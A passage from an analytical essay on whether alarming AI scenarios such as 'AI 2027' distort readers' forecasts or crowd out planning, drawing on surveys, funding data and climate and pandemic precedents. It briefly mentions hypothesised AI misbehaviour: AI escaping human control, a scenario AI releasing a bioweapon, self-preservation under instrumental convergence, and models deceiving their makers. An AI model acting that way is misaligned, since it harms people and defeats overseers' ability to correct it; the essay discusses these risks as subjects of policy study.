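But the evidence was inconclusive on whether readers had become more worried about humans losing control of AI, and it suggested little or no change in their expectations about AI replacing human workers. These readers had no control group either, and the questions about losing control were different before and after, which makes a real change harder to detect. Still, evidence that alarming texts worsen people's mood doesn't show that they distort people's forecasts.

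Hou and colleagues designed their study mainly to test wording. They gave another 718 people neutral explanations of AI, either in language that made the systems sound human or in plainer terms, and the wording made little difference to what people believed. A text's content may therefore matter more than its style. But the study did not compare a story with an argument, which is the comparison most relevant to *AI 2027*.

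### Small shifts and unstable answers

Members of the public often change their estimates in ways that are hard to interpret. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which 500 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a substantial loss of power, read one short argument, and estimated it again. Twenty percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and 65 percent didn't change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percent.

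Counterarguments changed people's estimates more than the arguments did. In an earlier round with 40 people, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they found the argument fairly compelling. If scenarios work in a similar way, a page of objections after the story could change readers' estimates more than the story does, and readers might then underestimate the danger instead.

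AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it more compelling than most of the real arguments. The argument that did least to raise estimates was that experts see a substantial chance of extinction, such as 5 percent. A reader of the poll suggested that the 5 percent figure may have lowered many participants' estimates, since the median participant had started at 11 percent.

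The format of a question can affect people's estimates far more than any text they read. AI Impacts got lower estimates from people who chose a range by pressing a button than from people who used other formats. The difference was larger in a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, described in a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance, the answer was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People whose answers depend this much on the format probably don't have a settled estimate for a scenario to distort.

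Stating an early date has little effect on its own. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults, described in *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) from UC Merced, where Menon teaches. Three groups read that experts expected AI to cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth read no date. People who read that the losses were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that they were decades away. Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". At the time of the experiment, 2026 was still two years away and AI could do much less, so the same text might have a different effect now.

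Only one small study seems to have randomly assigned people to read an AI crisis scenario and then asked them for probabilities. The pilot, described in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, involved 42 people from a chat group for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a frequent topic. About half first imagined being the American president. They read that China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI and that their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate attack, which 38% of them authorised.

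All 42 then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. Those who had read about the crisis gave estimates 5 to 9 percentage points higher. For example, they gave a 19 percent chance that the two countries would pause AI development together, compared with 13 percent in the other group. The sample is tiny, but a frightening story may make people expect a stronger response to the danger, as well as or instead of the disaster itself. Researchers who ask only about the disaster would miss such an effect.

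Many more people have encountered *AI 2027* than have taken part in all these experiments. By March 2026, a video about it from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had more than 10 million views, according to *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026). But in *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, written when the video had 8.9 million views, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed their behaviour. People had watched for 1.4 million hours in total, an average of just under ten minutes per view, or 29 percent of the video. Hou and colleagues counted only participants who passed a reading test, whereas many people who start an online video never reach the end, so the video's effect on the public could be smaller than an experiment would suggest.

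### When is a changed estimate a mistake?

None of these studies of AI texts shows that readers ended up believing the wrong thing. Showing this would require a standard for what they should have believed.

Suppose a reader gives loss of control a 10 percent chance. She then reads in a scenario that if AI does a company's research in secret, the public may not find out how capable it is until too late. The argument is new to her, and she decides that one this good is twice as likely to exist if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her odds should then double from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18 percent. Raising her estimate to 30 percent would add 12 points that the argument doesn't support, while keeping it at 10 percent would ignore what she learned.

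The lack of change among Field's experts could therefore be a good or a bad sign. It would be good if they already knew the arguments and sensibly didn't let a dramatic style sway them. But many had something to learn, since 63 percent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", which is one of the main arguments for expecting trouble. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like self-preservation. Field suspects that people defend their existing views and find it hard to revise them.

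In practice, nobody can say whether an argument should double a reader's odds or raise them by a tenth, but researchers can detect some errors without knowing this. If a reader's probabilities for mutually exclusive futures add up to 130 percent, or she thinks a theft followed by an arms race is more likely than the theft itself, she has made a mistake whatever the truth about AI. Researchers could check for such mistakes by asking people about several futures after they read a scenario, instead of only about extinction.

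Carroll's election experiment suggests another way to identify distortion. He decided which candidate's victory each student would imagine, so the assignment gave them no information about who would win, and any difference between the groups had to be distortion. Researchers could run a similar experiment with AI scenarios by randomly giving people either *AI 2027* or an equally detailed and well-argued story of gradual change. If each group came to favour the future it had read about, at least some of the change would probably come from reading only one side.

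A third group could read the arguments of *AI 2027* without the plot, and a fourth could read something unrelated. If the full story raised estimates of catastrophe by 15 points and the arguments alone raised them by 5, the story would have added 10 points without adding evidence. Some of that increase might still be learning, because a story can show how the steps of an argument fit together, so the researchers would also have to test how well readers understood the argument. If individual changes had a standard deviation of about 15 points, roughly 140 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 5 points. The total, 560 people, is about as many as AI Impacts polled in an informal survey.

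The Harvard results allow a rougher test. If newcomers raised their estimates because they had learned what better-informed people already knew, they should have moved toward those people's estimates. But attendees gave similar estimates before the event, however familiar they were with the subject, and afterward the less familiar ones gave higher estimates than the rest. That looks more like the effect of a persuasive evening than of learning what others already knew. It isn't proof, since the familiar attendees may have heard the arguments years ago and given them too little weight. A second survey a few months later would have shown whether the newcomers kept their new estimates.

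Kestin and Soares interpret the changes in readers' estimates as learning, partly because readers who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Newcomers gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. But a misleading story could also make readers more confident, so their confidence doesn't show whether they learned or were misled.

Readers' beliefs can eventually be checked against events, but a correct belief can rest on bad reasoning. For example, a reader might have moved her date for AGI from 2050 to 2035 when *AI 2027* appeared, only because the story gripped her. Forecasters have mostly moved their dates earlier since then, and Todd found that nearly all of them had underestimated progress. Her new date may well be more accurate, but the next gripping story could just as easily make her less accurate.

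The clearest known distortion concerns what the writers believed. Many readers mistook the *AI 2027* team's most likely year for its median, and we can tell this was wrong without knowing the future. Writers can test for such errors before publishing by asking a few dozen readers what probability they think the writers give the story. If the answers are far too high, the writers can print their own figure beside the title, where people who stop after ten minutes will see it.

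## Do extreme scenarios crowd out planning for likelier futures?

An extreme scenario can leave a reader with sensible beliefs about the future but less time for other problems. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender argued in 2023 that talk of AI doom was drawing public debate away from such problems. Lennard (2026) made the same argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in *The Intercept* in September after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had called for AI development to slow down. She calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She also finds the timing of the CEOs' calls suspicious, because opposition to data centres and support for classroom AI bans were growing across party lines.

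The timing can also be evidence against Lennard's argument. If people were turning against data centres in the same weeks that executives were warning of extinction, the warnings had not distracted them. But her complaint is mainly about what executives and politicians choose to discuss, and they may behave differently from the public. Extreme scenarios could reduce public concern about ordinary harms, draw money and staff away from work on those harms, or take up governments' limited time. Researchers have tested the effect on concern much more carefully than the other two.

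### Public concern

The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They tested 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines, all in *New York Times* style, so that what the groups read would differ only in topic.

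Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. If existential headlines distract people from immediate harms, participants who read them should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

| Effect of existential headlines on | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted *p* |
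|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
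| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Each *p* value is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the one observed, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. By that standard, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, in the first experiment, more capable of causing immediate harm too.

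Only one of the seven results for immediate harm is a drop. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of more than a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale is unlikely. In every group, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

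This is strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about budgets. Participants answered right after a brief exposure, and they rated each danger on its own scale, so they could raise every rating at once. A minister with one free slot in the legislative calendar has to choose between dangers. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the earlier experiments, but their test of the distraction hypothesis uses the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people humanise chatbots, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

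*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that when people do have to choose between AI dangers, they find messages about existential risk the least compelling overall. The study showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people will respond to some catastrophes.

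Two of the team's four members work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. They believe that the extinction risk is real and want to know how to get the public to demand regulation. They explain the result with ideas from other fields, such as that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The survey measured which messages people preferred but didn't track whether anyone went on to sign anything.

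Even so, a theme that moves so few people is unlikely to distract the public from jobs. It is more likely to hurt campaigners, who may spend years on a message that only people like themselves find compelling.

Stories can also widen the range of problems people think about. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. Without a story, most answers fell into three types: worse health, loss of a service, and violations of privacy. The entropy of the answers, a measure of their spread, was 2.33 bits without a story, 2.93 with one, and 3.70 when participants also discussed it interactively. These values are equivalent to an even split among about 5, 8 and 13 types. The discussion seems to have helped at least as much as the story. The stories were about medical AI rather than the end of the world,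 so they show what scenarios about ordinary subjects can do.

### Money and staff

Spring 2023 provides a rough natural experiment on whether attention to extinction crowds out other concerns. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If crowding out occurs, groups that work on present harms should have found it harder to get noticed and raise money afterwards.

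Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, as did searches for most of the best-known critics of AI's present harms, though searches for autonomous weapons fell. Interest in AI was rising generally, which could hide cases where existential risk drew attention away from other topics. A simple statistical model that allows for this general rise links an increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk to a decrease of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright, but an increase of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For most topics, the estimated effect is indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that no hidden cause moved several kinds of search at once, which is hard to believe of a year with as much AI news as 2023.

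Grants are a better test because they show what the same donor gave the same group before and after. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so these figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a gradual decline.

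The sums have since become much larger on both sides. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the safety nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that a further $40 billion a year depends on two AI companies going public. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for news coverage of AI. For more ordinary futures, fundsforNGOs' *OpenAI Foundation Commits $250 Million to Support Workers in the AI Era* (2026) describes a programme to help workers and economies adapt.

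These totals don't show whether one kind of work displaces another. A donor who made a fortune from AI shares and fears an AI takeover might otherwise have given to malaria research, in which case the loss falls outside AI. The journalism money could pay for reporters whom newspapers would not otherwise have hired, or it could draw existing reporters away from other stories. Finding out would require following individual donors and newsrooms over several years.

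Relying on donors whose wealth depends on AI companies could also leave planning for slow progress short of funds. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspects that several major safety donors are heavily exposed to such a crash. One commenter suggested that this might not matter, because funding would be worth much less in that world. That is plausible for work on preventing a takeover but wrong for work on slow progress, since governments and charities would need plans for a world in which AI disappoints just when the donors had the least to give.

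There is even less evidence about staff, though what specialists worry about may be a rough guide to what they work on. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. No single risk, extreme or ordinary, dominated their choices. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 percent, followed by the centralisation of power (24 percent), disinformation (22 percent), the loss of a shared sense of reality (22 percent) and dangerous AI capabilities (22 percent). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent.

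### Policy effort

Crowding out is most plausible in government, where time is scarcest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around well-documented social, economic and environmental harms.

At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle the other harms. This is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do the work. Days earlier, the Biden administration had issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini,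 who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of extinction diverts lawmakers' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive".

In October 2026, different parts of the American government were working on different AI dangers. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in a single week that month, a federal task force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. A federal system can pursue both because its parts have separate staff and powers, but a small country with one AI office may have to choose between them.

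These examples show that attention to extremes doesn't always push out everything else. But the charge of displacement is about how much more governments would have done about ordinary harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the examples can't show that.

Butterick (2026) instead argues in *Big AI to humanity* that science-fiction catastrophes don't point to realistic policy changes. He represents the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over generative AI, so he has his own idea of where policy should start. His point is easy to check for any given scenario by asking an official to list what she would immediately do differently after reading it.

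### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the focus on superintelligence leaves out resilience, a society's ability to absorb damage and recover from it. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend, is only one part of that set. A hospital that can keep treating patients using paper records during a cyberattack is resilient, whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI.

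They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. But they think that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects. They also expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping those models in a few hands. They observe that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its belief in an all-powerful superintelligence, and therefore see slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe.

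This suggests that extreme scenarios could displace other planning by making ordinary defences look useless, even if they don't take anyone's attention away from it. By the time the AI in *AI 2027* releases its biological weapon, no number of spare hospital beds would save anyone. Officials who plan from that ending will correctly conclude that resilience would avert almost none of its harm. But the same beds could save many lives in a future where repeated cyberattacks shut down hospitals, or where a terrorist uses AI to make a less effective pathogen.

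Kapoor and colleagues say resilience is neglected but don't measure the neglect, and their post announces a new research organisation that will work on resilience. Funding is starting to arrive, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* puts expected funding for AI resilience and medical research at $25 billion in the years ahead, without dividing the sum between them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to help essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, though part of this is subsidised access to OpenAI's own models. If these promises hold, resilience work may soon lack good research and capable institutions more than money.

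Planning for likelier futures can also crowd out planning for extreme ones. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, objects to setting "speculative" risks apart as a low priority and to not preparing for a danger because it isn't immediate enough. A government that acted only after documented harm would never prepare for a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet.

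### Planning for slow progress while expecting disaster

Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can still want plans for other futures. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that his best guess matches the scenario's race ending, with humans losing control mostly in 2028. But he points out that nobody involved is more than 95 percent sure of transformative AI within twenty years, so he wants some planning for futures in which AI advances slowly. He names geopolitical stability, climate change and general prosperity as worthwhile investments.

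His reason is that he thinks slow progress is how humanity might survive. If countries manage to halt AI development, they will have to deal with climate change themselves instead of leaving it for a superintelligence to solve. People who campaign for a pause but plan only for a fast takeoff have no plan for what to do if the pause happens.

He recommends "Kelly bets", named after a rule for gamblers who want their money to grow over many rounds without going broke. In the simplest case, where exactly one of several outcomes will happen, the gambler divides the entire stake among them in proportion to their probabilities. Someone who gives slow progress a 10 percent chance would then devote a tenth of their planning to it. In the earlier example, a planner maximizing expected value moves effort away from the top-ranked future only as returns there diminish, whereas a Kelly bettor spreads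 it from the start. The rule suits repeated bets better than a single gamble on humanity's future, but it guards against having nothing prepared for the future that arrives.

### A policy that serves both kinds of future

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is a well-known rival to *AI 2027* and came out in the same month. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually, and argues that people can stay in control without drastic measures. Later in 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third member of the *AI 2027* team wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk. The project grew out of a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term without finding any.

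They agreed that today's AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They wanted AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to have enough technical staff to follow what the industry is doing. They also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers. Both sides agreed that very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, though only the *AI 2027* side expected rapid progress.

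They all thought that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029, but a year later Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that something similar could well arrive before 2028. The policies don't depend on those dates, so they are useful to people who disagree about timing.

A law could help in both a fast takeoff and a gradual future if it made AI companies report on their most capable internal models, admit auditors, and protect employees who speak up. In a fast takeoff, a company might automate its research months before it releases a product that shows what its AI can do. Officials would learn of this from regular reports while they could still respond. In a gradual future, auditors might discover that a company knew its chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

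A policy that averts only a little of the harm in each future can still be one of the best available. In the earlier example, the expected losses were 0.8 for gradual change, 1.5 for disruption and 10 for catastrophe. If the reporting law averted 3 percent of the harm from each of the first two and 1 percent of the harm from catastrophe, it would be worth 0.024 + 0.045 + 0.10, or about 0.17. That is slightly more than the 0.16 from a retraining scheme that averts a fifth of the harm from gradual change and has no effect on the other two.

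Laws that would help against catastrophic AI risks may be easier to pass in response to more ordinary harms. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory testing, audits and liability rules, which would later help against catastrophic risks too. They admit that the effort could stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

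People who agree on a law may also disagree about how to carry it out. Auditors have limited hours, and the more they spend testing whether a newly trained model deceives its makers, the fewer they have for the hospitals and banks where older models make mistakes every day. Legislators can settle this disagreement in advance by giving each task its own staff.

### A policy that helps in one future and hurts in the other

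People disagree much more sharply about an international pause on training more capable AI. Max Harms wants to "slow things down". Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they reject it as the main defence. The Asterisk essay's joint position is that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. That position is compatible with a pause, because businesses could keep adopting existing models while the training of more capable ones was on hold.

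Suppose a three-year pause does 1 unit of harm if AI would have stayed under control anyway, by delaying better medicines and other benefits. If AI would otherwise have escaped control, the pause prevents 10 of the 200 units of harm. Starting the pause now is worthwhile if the chance of losing control is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Two people who agree on these harms and benefits will disagree about the pause if one puts that chance at 5 percent and the other at 50, but they would vote the same way on the reporting law.

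They could compromise on a pause that begins only after a warning, such as evidence that AI has taken over most of a company's research. Suppose the warning comes in 80 percent of the cases where people would otherwise lose control, and comes as a false alarm in 10 percent of the other cases.

| Chance of losing control | Pause now | Pause after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.89 | −0.02 |
| 5% | −0.45 | +0.31 |
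| 50% | +4.50 | +3.95 |

The person at 5 percent opposes an immediate pause but should support the conditional one. The person at 50 percent would accept the conditional pause as second best, since it misses a fifth of the disasters. On these figures, anyone who puts the chance above about 31 percent should prefer to pause now. That includes people as worried as Max Harms, though the conditional pause would still leave them much better off than no pause at all.

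The conditional pause also relies on the reporting law, because officials can't react to evidence that stays inside a company. If the chance of losing control is 5 percent, the plan is worthwhile only if the warning comes in time in at least 19 percent of the dangerous cases. In a takeoff that lasts a few months, even a prompt warning will be useless if governments still have to negotiate who may order a pause and how to verify that everyone has stopped.

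## What happened in fields that planned around worst cases?

Climate scientists, public health officials and bank regulators have used severe scenarios long enough to see some of the results. All three groups had sound reasons to study bad futures, but they had problems when people forgot what a scenario was for, or when they prepared for one kind of disaster and a different kind happened.

### A worst case that became "business as usual"

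Nobody can predict how much carbon dioxide people will emit this century, so climate scientists run their models on a handful of emissions scenarios, which they call pathways. The highest of the set published in 2011 was RCP8.5, named for the extra heating it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. In this pathway, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold.

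RCP8.5 was meant to explore the top of the range. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) puts it at around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without climate policy. This doesn't mean emissions had a 10 percent chance of going that high, because the scenarios weren't a random sample. But the pathway didn't seem absurd at the time, since global emissions had grown by 30 percent in a decade and clean energy was expensive.

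RCP8.5 was also useful for basic science, because strong heating makes the climate's response easier to distinguish from natural variation. But simulations based on it can mislead a town deciding how high to build a sea wall. Energy modellers knew the pathway was extreme, but many climate scientists who used it did not. It became widely known as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more.

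In their 2020 *Nature* article *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop presenting the worst-case emissions pathway as the most likely outcome. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had already questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for that pathway, in which people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short.

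Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, calling it "neither problematic nor misleading". One argument for it was that it had matched total emissions up to then better than the other pathways. This match is weak evidence about 2080, since the pathways differ most in later decades. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the "business as usual" label but didn't think the change would be "very substantive".

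The label does affect at least one important conclusion. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that policy and cheaper technology have reduced expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7°C. Someone who believed the world had been heading for RCP8.5 would put the reduction at 1.7°C.

### Is catastrophic warming overstudied or understudied?

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had neglected the worst possible effects of climate change, including societal collapse and human extinction. It cited computer searches of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The searches found that the reports underrepresented warming of 3°C or more relative to its likelihood, and that coverage had shifted toward warming of 2°C and below. The paper attributed the neglect to the focus on international targets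 of 1.5°C and 2°C and to a scientific culture that avoids drama.

"Climate Endgame" makes a case for studying extremes that resembles Weitzman's. It cites an 18 percent chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 4.5°C. It also argues that knowledge of worst cases can change policy, as research on "nuclear winter" did in the 1980s when it strengthened public support for disarmament.

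Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophe but denied that scientists were neglecting it. RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, accounted for about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. Burgess and colleagues warned that more emphasis on catastrophe could crowd out work on more plausible futures, and that fear can produce terrible policy. Predictions of disastrous overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

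Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Reply to Burgess et al* that this count measured the wrong thing. An emissions pathway describes only what people put into the air. Whether catastrophe follows also depends on how the Earth system responds, what damage the warming does, how fragile societies are, and how people react. If each of these five stages, counting emissions, independently had a 99 percent chance of passing without catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe in at least one would be 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent. The 99 percent figure is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how a disaster could follow from unremarkable emissions.

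Both complaints can be right. Scientists may have run too many studies with extreme emissions and too few on how moderate warming could lead to famine, war or state collapse. The two counts are also compatible, because a report that mentions RCP8.5 may be discussing the 2050s, when warming in that pathway would still be well below its 2100 level. Neither count shows that work on one kind of future displaced work on another.

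### How the newest climate scenarios treat the top pathway

The next IPCC assessment will use seven new scenarios, described in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026). The paper says the emissions in the older SSP5-8.5 scenario "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. The new set still includes an extreme scenario, called High, in which governments roll back existing climate policies and emissions are "as high as plausible", where plausible means having a non-negligible likelihood.

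The final data came out in September 2026. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compared them with the older set.

| | SSP5-8.5 (old top) | High (new top) | Medium (2025 policies continue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emitted in 2100 | 126 billion tonnes | 55 billion tonnes | 34 billion tonnes |
| Total emitted, 2024–2100 | about 7,600 billion tonnes | about 3,820 billion tonnes | about 2,810 billion tonnes |
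| Central estimate of warming by 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |

The top of the range of scenarios has fallen for the first time in four generations of climate modelling. The bottom has also risen, and every new scenario passes 1.5°C of warming at least temporarily, because emissions did not drop after 2020 as the most optimistic older pathway had assumed.

Van Vuuren and colleagues tried to prevent a repeat of the "business as usual" mistake. They removed the scenarios that assumed no climate policy, and they state that Medium is not a "most likely" scenario. They expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, but they don't assign probabilities, because that would take subjective judgments on which the field disagrees. Readers who want to reweight the scenarios still have to find probabilities elsewhere.

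Lowering the top emissions pathway doesn't rule out extreme warming. If the climate proves unusually sensitive, the High pathway could lead to 4.4°C of warming by 2100, the upper end of Hausfather's 5–95 percent range. Even the Medium pathway has a one in four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. This supports Kemp and colleagues' view that extreme outcomes don't require extreme emissions.

After the RCP8.5 pathway was retired, President Trump wrote in May 2026 that a UN committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" RCP8.5 was never a projection of what would happen, but years of calling it "business as usual" probably made the accusation easier to believe.

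### The pandemic Britain prepared for

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, found in its first report, *Module 1 report* (2024), that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". This contradicted the view of many experts in 2019, who considered the UK one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic.

British officials planned for each major hazard using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of what could happen. They had two for infectious diseases. These are the figures from 2019:

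| Scenario | Deaths | Other casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Another emerging infectious disease | 200 | 2,000 |

Officials based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus whose 2002–2003 outbreak did not become a pandemic. Their scientific advisers had said that a new outbreak of this sort was probable but that they could not estimate its size. The risk assessment had no scenario between an outbreak killing 200 people and a flu killing 820,000. Hallett rejects the claim that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan", because SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had shown that another outbreak, even a pandemic, was possible.

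The flu scenario was severe enough, but it led officials to build the wrong capabilities. The country's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, assumed that stopping a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. It therefore aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. It did not mention suppression, which means reducing infections enough that the epidemic shrinks.

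The flu scenario also left out the effect of countermeasures, on the grounds that it would depend on the virus. In terms of the earlier planning formula, officials came close to assuming that the share of harm they could avert was zero. The SARS scenario did assume that tracing patients' contacts would work, but only for about 2,000 cases. Nobody prepared a system to test people and trace contacts nationwide.

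Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a significantly bigger error than planning for flu instead of a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed that the country should have planned to prevent mass illness. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed, because he thought the government also needed a plan for when prevention fails.

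Officials who don't plan to stop a disease have no reason to study the side effects of trying to stop it. In 2022, a government board noted that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25 percent fall in national output between February and April 2020, yet the country's pandemic risk assessment did not fully cover measures like lockdown.

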